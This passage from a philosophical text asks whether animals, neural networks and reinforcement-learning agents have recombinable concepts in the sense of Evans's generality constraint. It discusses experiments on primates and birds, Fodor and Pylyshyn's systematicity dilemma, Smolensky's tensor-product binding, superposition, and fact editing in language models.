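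The choice of partner has a simple associative explanation, since opening the better partner's door had led to food more often. But a chimpanzee that unlocks the door only when the rope is too long seems to represent another chimpanzee pulling the other end before that happens. The chimpanzees already had experience of the rope and the door, though, so they may have been remembering a situation instead of imagining a new one.

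Danón cites observations of wild chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of the Congo, arriving at underground termite nests with one stick for making a hole and another for fishing out the termites. They apparently have the nest in mind before they reach it, when nothing in front of them shows what they will need. This is better evidence of stimulus-independence than Betty's hook. But the chimpanzees have fished for termites many times before, so the thought isn't new. It is hard to find an animal whose thought is clearly both unprompted and new.

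### Shared parts in the monkey brain

Behaviour leaves it uncertain whether an animal uses the same ability twice or two similar abilities. Sina Tafazoli and colleagues looked for reuse in the brain itself, in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025). They trained monkeys to look at a coloured shape and report either its shape or its colour by moving their eyes. The monkeys answered along one of two diagonal lines, depending on the task:

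| | Answer along the first line | Answer along the second line |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the shape | Task 1 | Not used |
| Judge the colour | Task 2 | Task 3 |

The monkeys had to work out the current task from their rewards. While they did so, the researchers recorded neurons in several parts of the brain. They found that the same pattern of activity across many neurons represented the colour in both colour tasks. Another shared pattern represented the eye movement in both tasks that used the first line. In each task, the brain appeared to pass information from the relevant stimulus pattern to the relevant movement pattern.

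This finding comes closer than any of the behavioural experiments to showing that an animal uses the same representation in two tasks. If the monkey had a separate mechanism for each task, the two mechanisms would not need to represent colour in the same way. But the shared patterns are vehicles of representation, and we can't infer from them alone that the monkey's thoughts have the same structure.

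The monkeys had also practised all three tasks. The empty cell in the table, judging shape and answering along the second line, would have made an excellent held-out combination, because the monkeys could already do each part separately. If they could do both together without further training, the shared patterns would look much more like concepts.

### Bonobo calls

Bonobos combine their calls. In *Extensive compositionality in wild bonobos* (2025), Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend studied how these combinations get their meaning. They made about 700 recordings of wild bonobos and noted some 300 features of each call's circumstances, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They treated calls as close in meaning if bonobos gave them in similar circumstances, much as a linguist may compare two words by the contexts in which they appear.

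Four kinds of combination were compositional, meaning that their use was related to the use of the separate calls. In three of the four, one call seemed to modify the other rather than just add its own meaning. English has both kinds of combination. A "blond dancer" is blond and is a dancer, but a "bad dancer" may be a good person who dances badly.

These call combinations don't show that bonobo thoughts have the same structure. A bonobo might give one call when it is excited and another when it wants company, and give both when it is excited and wants company, without having a thought in two parts. It could also have learned a combination in which one call modifies the other as a whole. The study did not test whether listeners understood new combinations, and four combinations are few enough to memorise.

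Baboons rarely combine different calls to make a new meaning, yet the playback experiments suggest that listeners combine what they know about the callers, the calls and the hierarchy. Seyfarth and Cheney therefore argue that structured thought about social life came before structured language. If they are right, an animal's thoughts can have more structure than its signals do.

### Which combinations were new?

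The experiments differ a good deal in whether they tested a combination that the animal had not met before:

| Experiment | Held-out combination? |
|---|---|
| Rats and the food that made them sick | Yes: the action had never led to a food they disliked |
| Rats in the maze | Yes: they had never had a shock in the maze |
| Jays in 1998 | Only in part: each tray was new, but the foods and delays were the same as in training |
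| Jays that learned of a new rate of decay | Yes: they had not found that cache rotten |
| Pigeons and the red and green lights | Yes, but an old rule was enough |
| Baboons and staged quarrels | Yes, provided that they had never heard such a reversal |
| Betty the crow | Doubtful: she had already seen hooked wire |
| Rooks with wire | Yes: they had no experience of hooked wire |
| Chimpanzees recruiting a helper | No: they already knew the rope and the door |
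| Monkeys switching tasks | No: they had practised all three |
| Bonobo calls | No: the researchers recorded natural behaviour |

Even the clearest of these tests each involve only a few combinations. They are enough to support the weak version of the constraint for rats, jays and baboons. To support the strong version, researchers would need to show that an animal can form every sensible pairing from a whole set of things and properties it can represent, and nobody has come close to doing this.

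### Do animals understand relations?

Charles Darwin thought that human and animal minds differ only in degree. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli disagree in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). They compare minds with a physical symbol system, which stores symbols and combines them according to rules, as a computer program does. In their view, animals approximate its "higher-order, systematic, relational capabilities" far less well than people do.

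They accept that animals respond to relations they can perceive, such as one thing being above another. But they deny that animals can think of a relation in the abstract, so that things that look nothing alike can play the same role in it. A person, for example, can see that a bully in a playground and a country massing troops on a border are both making threats.

Experiments on sameness illustrate their argument. Pigeons can learn to peck one button when 16 icons on a screen are all the same and another when they are all different, and they can do this with icons they have never seen. This looks like a concept of sameness. But the pigeons do much worse with only a few icons, and a simpler explanation predicts this. They may be responding to how varied the display is. One measure of variety is entropy, which is 0 if all the icons are the same and log<sub>2</sub> *n* if there are *n* different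 ones:

- 16 different icons: log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4
- 4 different icons: log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2
- 2 different icons: log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1

A pigeon that has learned to tell displays with an entropy of 4 bits from displays with an entropy of 0 may not know how to respond to two different icons, which have an entropy of 1 bit, though most people would call them different. With 16 icons, a success semanticist could not tell whether the pigeon's state is about sameness or variety, because the same pecks would succeed either way. Pigeons' responses to smaller displays help distinguish the two contents, and they favour variety.

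The psychologist Edward Wasserman, who ran many of these experiments, was not persuaded that the gap is fixed. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), he suggests that animals might do better if they first had the experiences that lead human children to think about relations, though nobody yet knows what those experiences are. In 2015, Anna Smirnova, Wasserman and colleagues reported some support for this. They trained two hooded crows to match identical items, without any training on relations, and then showed them cards with pairs of shapes. When the sample was a pair of identical shapes, the crows tended to choose another identical pair, even though none of the shapes matched the sample. Penn and colleagues could reply that the crows might still have been matching variety, since an identical pair has an entropy of 0 and a mixed pair 1.

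Other critics accepted the gap but explained it differently. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether people owe their grasp of relations to external symbols, such as words. If so, a person who grew up without symbols might do no better than a crow. Penn and colleagues hold that language or culture alone can't explain the difference. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes the apparent gap to the extinction of all our closest relatives, and calls it premature to conclude that one trait explains everything. That extinction may well explain why the gap looks so wide today, but it has no bearing on whether a living baboon can think about relations.

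The baboon experiments are the hardest for Penn and colleagues to explain, because a listener has to distinguish Sylvia threatening Hannah from Hannah threatening Sylvia, the same kind of rearrangement as "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". They could reply that a particular sound marks the threatener in every trial, so the listener need only connect a voice, a sound and a place in the hierarchy. To answer them, researchers would have to show that baboons recognise the same role when the threat takes a different form, such as a silent chase or the theft of food.

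If baboons failed such a test, that would show they have no general concept of threatening. They could still combine each individual they know with a rank and a family, just as a jay can combine a kind of food with a place. Evans's constraint applies only to the concepts a thinker has, so an animal that lacked a relational concept would have fewer and simpler thoughts, but this wouldn't show that its thoughts have no parts.

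## Can a neural network with distributed states have recombinable parts?

An artificial neural network consists of simple, connected units. Each unit holds a number, called its activation, which depends on the activations of the units that feed into it and on the weights, or strengths, of the connections. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network produces good outputs. Nobody writes concepts into the network, so if it has any, we have to look for them in its activations and weights.

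In the simplest networks, each unit stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, many units together stand for each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, illustrates both with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input had a separate unit for every letter in each of seven positions, but its output units stood for features of sounds. For the vowel in "we", the units for "front", "tensed" and "high frequency" were on and the unit for "nasal" was off. Other sounds used the same units in other patterns.

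If a network represents a concept across units that also help represent many other concepts, it is unclear whether different thoughts can share that concept as a part.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Suppose a network has one unit for John, one for Mary and one for loving. It represents the thought that John loves Mary by switching on all three, but it would represent the thought that Mary loves John the same way.

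Its designers could separate the two thoughts by adding units for "John as lover", "Mary as loved" and so on. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that "John as lover" would then be no more related to "John as loved" than to "has a handle". A network could have the units for one thought and lack those for the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called minds with such gaps "punctate" and denied that any exist. An animal with a punctate mind might learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but be unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

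The same problem affects reasoning. People who can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" can also infer it from "it is cold, wet and dark". In a network with one unit for each whole thought, these inferences need separate connections, so a designer could provide one without the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks face a dilemma:

- If a network's states have no parts, the network cannot explain why the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others.
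- If its states do have parts, and its processes respond to them, the network merely implements a symbol system, much as the transistors in a computer implement a program. Psychologists should then study the symbols and leave the network to people who study brains.

In *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, Martínez-Manrique writes that the dilemma depends on three claims: that thought is widely systematic, that only compositional representations can plausibly explain this, and that having such representations makes something a symbol system. Critics have attacked all three.

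The dilemma was meant to show that networks are not an alternative to the language of thought hypothesis. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a network could satisfy the generality constraint, because a network that implements a symbol system has recombinable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that such networks are possible. The first half of the dilemma could show that a network lacks concepts, but only if the network's states have no parts.

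Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not show that distributed states lack compositional structure. They described a network with one unit for each concept and added that nothing relevant would change if each concept occupied a group of units. If that were right, no network could have compositional states, not even one that implements a computer. Fodor and Pylyshyn make an exception for such networks, but Chalmers argues that the need for an exception shows their argument is flawed.

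Chalmers traces the mistake to the assumption that a network must always represent a concept with the same units in the same way. A distributed network can represent John by one pattern when he is the lover and by a related pattern when he is loved.

### Adding patterns together

Smolensky developed a general method for doing this, in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It divides a thought into roles, such as the lover and the loved, and fillers, which are whatever occupies the roles. Each role and each filler has a vector, or list of numbers:

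- John = (1, 0)
- Mary = (0, 1)
- lover = (1, 0)
- loved = (0, 1)

To put a filler into a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. A filler (*a*, *b*) and a role (*c*, *d*) give four products, *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*, and a separate unit holds each one. Mathematicians call the result an outer product, which is the simplest kind of tensor product. The network represents a whole thought by adding the patterns for its filled roles:

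| | Unit 1 (*ac*) | Unit 2 (*ad*) | Unit 3 (*bc*) | Unit 4 (*bd*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mary as loved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **John loves Mary** | **1** | **0** | **0** | **1** |
| Mary as lover | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| John as loved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mary loves John** | **0** | **1** | **1** | **0** |

The two thoughts involve the same people and the same roles, but their patterns differ. (In a larger network, the verb could fill a third role.)

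The network can also recover the parts. To find the lover in a pattern (*p*, *q*, *r*, *s*), it multiplies by the lover vector (*u*, *v*) as follows:

(*pu* + *qv*, *ru* + *sv*)

For "John loves Mary", this gives (1 × 1 + 0 × 0, 0 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (1, 0), the vector for John. For "Mary loves John", it gives (0, 1), the vector for Mary.

In this example, each unit stands for one person in one role, which is the arrangement that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. The units work this way only because each vector contains a single 1. We can make the roles overlap by changing the vector for loved to (0.6, 0.8). "Mary as loved" then becomes (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), so "John loves Mary" becomes (1, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Reading this pattern with the lover vector now gives (1, 0.6), which is John mixed with some Mary.

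The 0.6 comes from the overlap between the roles, since 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. To remove it, the network needs a read-out vector that gives 1 when multiplied by the lover vector and 0 when multiplied by the loved vector. The vector (1, −0.75) does this:

- With lover: 1 × 1 + (−0.75) × 0 = 1
- With loved: 1 × 0.6 + (−0.75) × 0.8 = 0

Reading "John loves Mary" with (1, −0.75) gives (1, 0.6 − 0.6) = (1, 0), which recovers John with no trace of Mary. Likewise, reading it with (0, 1.25) recovers Mary as the one loved. Such corrected read-outs exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

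We can also use distributed patterns for the people, with John as (0.6, 0.8) and Mary as (0.8, −0.6). "John loves Mary" is then (1.08, 0.64, 0.44, −0.48). No unit stands for John or for Mary, and two of the four units sum contributions from both. But reading the pattern with (1, −0.75) gives (1.08 − 0.48, 0.44 + 0.36) = (0.6, 0.8). This is exactly John, so a distributed representation need not be approximate.

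The read-out vectors depend only on the roles. So if the network acquires a vector for Anne, it can recover that vector from "Anne loves John" the first time this thought occurs, and from "John loves Anne" as well. It finds the lover in the same way whoever the lover is, just as the parts robot had one rule for moving hot boxes.

The method needs many more units to represent thoughts within thoughts. If each person and each role takes ten numbers, a person in a role needs 10 × 10 = 100 units. To represent Anne's belief that John loves Mary, the network has to put John into a role that is itself inside another role, and this takes 1,000 units. Smolensky says that as structures get larger, the performance of a network of fixed size declines gradually rather than suddenly.

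### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990) rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. In a symbol system, a symbol for John is present whenever the sentence "John loves Mary" is, and later steps in the person's thinking respond to that symbol. In Smolensky's network, only the activations of the units are present. Fodor and McLaughlin thought that the vectors for John and Mary were only our way of analysing these activations, and that the vectors couldn't cause anything because they weren't actually present in the network.

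This worry is reasonable because the activations alone don't determine what the parts are. For example, the pattern (1, 0, 0.6, 0.8) means that John loves Mary if the vector for loved is (0.6, 0.8). If the vector for loved is (0, 1), the same pattern represents a lover (1, 0.6) and a loved one (0, 0.8), neither of which stands for a particular person.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder replied in 1990 by distinguishing two kinds of compositionality. As Martínez-Manrique explains them, a concatenative representation literally contains its parts, as a written sentence contains words. A functional one need not, provided that there are reliable general processes for building it from its parts and for getting them back. Arithmetic offers an easy example. Let John be 1 and Mary be 2, and represent "*x* loves *y*" by the number 2<sup>*x*</sup> × 3<sup>*y*</sup>:

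- John loves Mary: 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> = 18
- Mary loves John: 2<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>1</sup> = 12

Factoring 18 into primes recovers the part that stands for John, although neither of the number's digits stands for him. Van Gelder held that this kind of compositionality is enough to explain systematicity.

Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that if the network has to recover the symbol for John before it can reason about him, its reasoning still uses an explicit symbol. Chalmers therefore looked for a network that could work on whole patterns without taking them apart. In 1990, he trained one network to compress sentences into distributed patterns and another to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive form. The second network also succeeded with sentences it had not been trained on. It responded to the structure of the sentences without extracting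 their words.

Smolensky's patterns allow similar operations. In the four-unit network with non-overlapping roles, swapping unit 1 with unit 2 and unit 3 with unit 4 turns (1, 0, 0, 1) into (0, 1, 1, 0), so "John loves Mary" becomes "Mary loves John". The same swap reverses the roles of any two people, and the network never produces a separate vector for either person.

Chalmers's experiment shows that distributed patterns can support processes sensitive to structure. It is harder to settle whether the parts themselves have effects. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that a network's processing operates on individual activations, whereas the meaningful patterns are descriptions of many activations. But a description of many small things can still identify a cause. The pressure in a tyre is a fact about many molecules, and it explains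 why the tyre burst. Similarly, if a network's connections apply the read-out (1, −0.75), then replacing John with Mary as the lover changes what the network does next. Those connections also determine which analysis of (1, 0, 0.6, 0.8) is correct, because they process it as John loving Mary and not as a relation between two parts that stand for no one.

This is a good reply if a part is something that makes its own difference to later processing. The generality constraint gives us no reason to require that parts also be physically separate, although the reply will not satisfy someone who does require this. Even a computer may store a compressed sentence without keeping a separate copy of each word.

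### Could a network have been unsystematic?

Another objection is that showing networks can be systematic doesn't explain why they would be. Martínez-Manrique reports that Kenneth Aizawa distinguishes exhibiting systematicity from explaining it. A network that can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" exhibits systematicity, but a theory explains systematicity only if it shows that systematicity follows from the theory's own principles.

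Smolensky's method does not pass this test. Suppose somebody disconnects unit 2 in the first version of the example, so that its activation is always 0. "John loves Mary" is still (1, 0, 0, 1), but "Mary loves John" is now (0, 0, 1, 0), which represents Mary as a lover but not whom she loves. The damaged network still uses tensor products, yet it has the sort of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said we never find.

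Aizawa believes that symbol systems have the same problem. Grzankowski's mental language is a symbol system that allows "Mary loves Peter" but not "Peter loves Mary". To allow both, its designer has to choose a more liberal grammar, just as the network's designer has to leave unit 2 connected. Martínez-Manrique still prefers the classical explanation as more robust, and thinks no reply on behalf of networks has satisfied most of their defenders.

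A better explanation for either kind of system might come from its history. Evolution or training could favour systems that reuse what they learn, because the alternative is to learn each combination separately. But Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that training a network on perfectly systematic data does not by itself make it generalise systematically. They find more success with meta-learning, in which a network practises many related tasks and so learns how to learn new ones.

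Aizawa's point matters a great deal for explaining why human thought is systematic, but less for deciding whether a given network has concepts. A network that can recombine its parts satisfies the generality constraint, even if a similar network with a broken unit would not.

### Does a network have separate beliefs?

In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised a problem about whole beliefs rather than their parts. Suppose Alice believes that she can read her email at the office and that she can meet her assistant there, and she wants to do both. We ordinarily think she might go one day because of her belief about the email alone. This makes sense only if the two beliefs are separate states that can cause behavior independently.

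Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 input units, 4 units in a middle layer and one output unit to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", were true or false. All the weights played a part in every judgement. When they trained another network on the same propositions plus one more, its weights were different throughout. They concluded that no part of such a network is the belief that dogs have fur, so no single belief causes its output. If human memory works like this, they argued, people do not have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

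The argument is also a problem for success semantics, because Whyte's definition R identifies a belief by what it tends to cause when combined with desires. If everything the agent has stored contributes to each action, it is hard to say which belief caused the action.

But facts can share all their weights and still be independent. Take a network with two inputs, each with a weight of 0.5, whose output is the weighted sum. Question A has the inputs (1, 1), and question B has the inputs (1, −1):

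| Weights | Answer to A | Answer to B |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 (yes) | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 (no) |
| (0, 0) | 0 (no) | 0 (no) |
| (1, 0) | 1 (yes) | 1 (yes) |

Both weights affect both answers, yet setting both weights to 0 changes only the answer to A, and setting them to (1, 0) changes only the answer to B. Each fact corresponds to a direction in which the weights can change together, rather than to a single weight. The network could therefore have stored propositions separately even though adding one altered all the weights.

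Two separately stored beliefs could still always act together. Andy Clark's reply broadly relies on the distinction between a network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, and its activations, which vary with what it is doing. In NETtalk, for example, the activations formed groups, such as one for vowels and one for consonants, even though the weights showed no such division. Similarly, a pattern corresponding to Alice's belief about the email could be active when she leaves for the office, while no pattern for her belief about the assistant is active.

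A success semanticist could also give up the assumption that every belief is a separate cause. Whyte started with the success conditions of whole sets of beliefs, and Stalnaker treated a believer's total state as one set of possible worlds. On either approach, we can ask what Alice would have done if she had thought the office had no internet connection. If she would have stayed at home, her belief about the email mattered to what she did, however her brain stores it.

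### More features than units

The corrected read-outs for the lover and the loved worked because there were only two roles, each with two numbers. But modern networks often represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) explain in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that individual units then respond to several apparently unrelated things.

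Suppose a robot has just two units for describing a box, and uses them for three properties:

- hot = (1, 0)
- wet = (−0.5, 0.87)
- heavy = (−0.5, −0.87)

A box that is hot and wet has the pattern (0.5, 0.87). The dot product of this pattern with each of the three vectors is about 0.5 for hot, 0.5 for wet and −1 for heavy. If the robot attributes a property whenever the result is above zero, it gets this box right. But if a box is hot, wet and heavy, the three vectors add up to (0, 0). A box with none of these properties has the same pattern, so no read-out can distinguish the two boxes.

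Superposition still allows recombination, but it can make some combinations unreliable. Recombination works best when few of the features are present at once. Superposition therefore limits how many things a network can think at once, and the network might fail the strong version of the generality constraint if a combination it lost were a single thought that made sense. This robot can attribute one property at a time to a box without trouble.

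### One picture, two networks

Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training produces a worse kind of disorder, which they call fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if changing the representation of one feature also changes the representation of others. For example, the units that change a person's hair colour in a picture might also change the leaves in the background.

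Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the contrast with two networks that produce exactly the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point as input and gives the point's colour as output. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time, with no fixed goal. For the second, the researchers took a network of the same shape, gave it random weights and trained it in the usual way to copy the skull.

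Internally, the networks were very different. In the Picbreeder network, a symmetrical pattern appeared in the early layers, and particular units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network built the two sides of the skull from separate patterns, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, some weights controlled recognisable features, such as the height of the mouth, and one made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight just distorted the picture.

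Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was equally tidy but used combinations of weights, like the directions in the example with questions A and B. They moved all the weights together in random directions and found the same contrast. They don't attribute it to the training algorithm alone, because in earlier work, networks that evolved towards a fixed target picture were also more bloated than those people had bred without a target.

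These networks are far from being believers. Each draws a single picture, and we cannot ask either one for the same skull with a wider mouth. The experiment therefore shows how the networks are organised and what small changes to their weights would do, but not what they can recombine in use. It also illustrates Evans's point about his two speakers of a hundred sentences, that identical performance can hide a great difference in structure. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two networks may give the same outputs on everything we normally observe and still respond differently when we intervene to change something inside them.

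The evidence that larger models have fractured concepts is weaker. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They infer that it used different mechanisms for stationery and animals, but a single mechanism for adding could also fail if the words for animals supplied it with the wrong numbers. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but we can't tell from correct answers whether it acquired one general ability to add or enough separate ones to cover all the usual cases.

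A model trained on moves in the board game Othello offers better evidence, because other researchers examined its internal workings. A person would use one rule for flipping discs anywhere on the board, but the model kept track of the board with many narrow rules. One of them applied only when a player had just moved to a certain square and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied.

Fracture is a more serious problem for the generality constraint than overlap, because a network whose patterns overlap can still use the same ability in every thought about love. If a network counts bricks with one mechanism and apples with another, it has two abilities where we would expect one, even if it counts both perfectly. The imaginary bee that represents yellow one way for flowers and another way for its hive has the same problem.

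### Tacit knowledge in language models

Martin Davies proposed conditions under which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule, meaning that the rule guides its behaviour without being written down anywhere inside it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can meet them. Take a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with the name of a city. Davies's conditions are:

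- *Semantic description*: the inputs and outputs have meanings.
- *Causal systematicity*: outputs that follow a common pattern in meaning have a common cause inside the network. For example, one mechanism is responsible for all the answers that depend on the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris.
- *Syntactic structure*: the relevant inputs share a property that sets this mechanism going, such as a pattern of activation that occurs whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower.

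Davies himself denied that networks with distributed representations meet the last condition. Such a network may represent coffee differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the mechanism may have no single pattern to respond to.

Budding replies that the patterns only have to be close together. A language model turns each word into a long vector, and words with similar meanings have similar vectors. If the mechanism responds to a whole region of vectors, it can respond to coffee in both phrases. This seems right, since a person can recognise the letter *A* in two people's handwriting. But closeness does not guarantee a shared mechanism, because a network can learn to treat neighbouring vectors differently, so we have to examine the network's internal processing to find out whether it has one.

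Budding's evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in an early language model, GPT-J, in 2022. They first disrupted the model's activations until it gave wrong answers, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. The results pointed to certain middle layers, where they changed the weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to paraphrases and mostly didn't affect unrelated facts. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

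The edit is called rank-one because it adds a single outer product to the weights, the same kind of pattern that put John into the role of lover. It is also a large-scale version of changing the answer to question A without changing the answer to B, which makes it a good reply to Ramsey, Stich and Garon. We can evidently change facts one at a time even when a network stores them in shared weights.

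Budding admits that the edits sometimes missed a paraphrase or affected other facts, and suggests superposition as one possible reason. It is also unclear where the model stores a fact, because Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the ones Meng's method had picked out. Either the fact was stored in several places, or an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it.

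Even a perfect edit of this kind would not establish that the model's thoughts have parts. It would show that one state about the Eiffel Tower guides many different sentences, which is also true of the list robot's belief that box A is hot. To find parts, we would need to change whatever in the model stands for the Eiffel Tower and see what it says about the tower's location, height and builder change to match. We would also want to change whatever stands for being in Paris and see the effect on what it says about every building there. Budding doesn't claim that tacit knowledge amounts to belief, and leaves open whether it involves concepts.

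### Which constraint can a network meet?

If the generality constraint concerns abilities, distributed representation doesn't prevent a network from meeting it. Smolensky's network can put any person it represents into either role and then recover who is in each. It uses one procedure for each role, so it also has the shared abilities that were Evans's reason for the constraint. Its patterns overlap, but the corrected read-outs remove the mixing completely. Superposition would make some networks less reliable, but humans also lose track when they think about too much at once.

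A constraint on vehicles is harder to meet, and how hard depends on what counts as a part. Fodor and McLaughlin required each part to be physically present whenever the whole thought is. Smolensky's patterns fail this standard, and only networks that keep separate symbols can meet it. A looser standard requires only that the network's own processes can respond to each part. Smolensky's patterns meet it, but the network that learned to copy the skull seems to have no parts for the mouth or the eyes even by this standard. The looser standard is better because it explains how a thought's structure affects what the thinker does.

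A designer who chooses the vectors for people and roles can calculate the read-outs from them. A trained network has to learn both the vectors and the read-outs, and its success with familiar combinations does not prove that it has.

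## Do policies trained by reward recombine what they represent?

A policy maps what an agent observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error, and its only feedback is a reward for doing well. Nobody tells it which features of its surroundings matter. As with the list robot and the parts robot, we can't tell from the agent's success in familiar situations whether its policy has reusable parts.

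### An agent that learns about mass

Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, built a simple learning agent and asked whether it satisfies Evans's constraint. The agent's world contains 27 objects, which it knows only by the numbers 1 to 27. Each object has a mass, a size and an electric charge, and each of these properties has three possible values. Since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, every combination occurs exactly once. The agent can't perceive any of the properties, but it can do two experiments that depend on each:

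| Hidden property | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Mass | Hang the object from a spring scale; hit it with a fixed momentum |
| Charge | Move it past a compass; place it near a test charge |
| Size | Grasp it; submerge it in a bucket of water |

In each round, the agent receives a random object, chooses an experiment and predicts one of its three possible outcomes. It gets a reward if the prediction is correct. Six of the 18 possible predictions are correct for any given object, so a random guess succeeds a third of the time. Ried and colleagues also gave the agent a kind of boredom, which makes it move on to another experiment once it strongly favours one outcome. Without it, the agent could keep collecting rewards by repeating one safe prediction about each object.

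The agent's memory is a network of nodes, called clips, in three layers: 27 for the objects, nine in the middle and 18 for the predictions. To make a prediction, the agent starts at the object's clip, moves at random to one middle clip, and moves from there to a prediction. Each connection has a weight *h*, and the probability of moving from clip *i* to clip *j* is that connection's share of the total weight leaving *i*:

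*P*(*j* | *i*) = *h<sub>ij</sub>* / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *h<sub>ik</sub>*

For example, if three connections leave a clip and their weights are 8, 1 and 1, the agent takes the first one 80 per cent of the time. All the weights start at 1, and a reward increases the weights of the two connections the agent has just used.

The middle clips mean nothing at first. Suppose object 2 is heavy and the agent happens to reach a correct prediction about hitting it through a middle clip M. The reward strengthens the connections from object 2 to M and from M to that prediction. Other heavy objects respond the same way when hit, so the agent also tends to earn rewards when it goes through M for those objects. Heavy objects also all give a high reading on the scale, so M comes to lead to the prediction of a high reading too. Eventually M works as a label for heavy objects.

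Ried and colleagues checked whether such labels had formed. Every object has exactly one mass, so if three clips stand for the three values of mass, every object should have a strong connection to exactly one of them. The same three clips should also predict the outcomes of both experiments on mass and of no other experiments. In a group of 20 agents, they found an average of 3.00 hidden properties, the correct number, but only 7.65 distinct labels. A perfect agent would have nine, so a typical agent was missing one or two.

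### From a push to a scale

Suppose the agent has often hit object 2 but has never put it on the scale. It can still work out what the scale will read in two steps:

1. Object 2 is heavy. (The agent learned this by hitting object 2.)
2. Heavy things give a high reading. (It learned this by weighing other objects.)

A simpler agent with two layers connects each object directly to predictions. Nothing it has learned about other objects can help it with object 2, so it has to guess.

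To test this difference, Ried and colleagues left one pairing of an object with an experiment out of training. The three-layer agents predicted the result of that pairing correctly 69 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across agents. The two-layer agents stayed at one third, the rate for guessing.

The three-layer agents needed far more training. Ried and colleagues gave them 5 million rounds, whereas the two-layer agents were right about 90 per cent of the time on familiar pairings after 10,000. With 27 × 6 = 162 pairings, that is roughly 31,000 rounds per pairing compared with 62.

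This complicates the idea that brains have reusable parts because storing every belief separately would take too much learning. An ideal three-layer agent does store less. It needs 99 strong connections, while a two-layer agent needs 162. Of the 99, 81 link each object to its three labels and 18 link each label to its two predictions. But finding those 99 connections took much longer. In the published version of the study, *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* (2022), Eva, Ried and colleagues accept that memorising may be the most efficient method in a small world, but argue that labels become more useful as the agent meets more new cases.

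### How general are the agent's concepts?

Ried and colleagues claim only that their agent partly meets the generality constraint. Each label applies to nine objects, so a concept of heaviness would appear in nine of the agent's thoughts. They compare this to the limited generality that Carruthers considers sufficient for concepts, and accept that Evans required more.

The held-out test is also closer to a test of flexible use than of recombination, because the agent had already classed object 2 as heavy before it had to predict the scale's reading for that object. It only had to draw a new conclusion from that classification. A better test of recombination would add a 28th object, let the agent hit it a few times and then have the agent predict the scale's reading. The agent would have to apply an existing label to a new object, as the parts robot did when box E arrived. It would probably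 succeed, because its labels already lead to the right predictions, but Ried and colleagues do not report trying this.

A more serious limitation is that every route passes through only one middle clip, so the agent never uses two properties at once. Whether an object floats depends on both its mass and its size. Someone who can think of an object as heavy and as small can combine the two and expect it to sink. This agent would need a separate label for each combination of mass and size to learn to predict floating. The problem doesn't arise in the study because each of the six experiments depends on a single property.

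Ried and colleagues used two experiments for each property because, if only the scale depended on mass, a label for heavy objects would be no different from a copy of the scale's reading. Nanay's simultaneous equations follow the same reasoning, since a belief needs to contribute to several actions before we can say what it is about. Two experiments are still very few, and the agent's labels, like the chess program's states, do nothing outside one small task. Eva and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of concepts may fit the same evidence, especially in a more complicated world.

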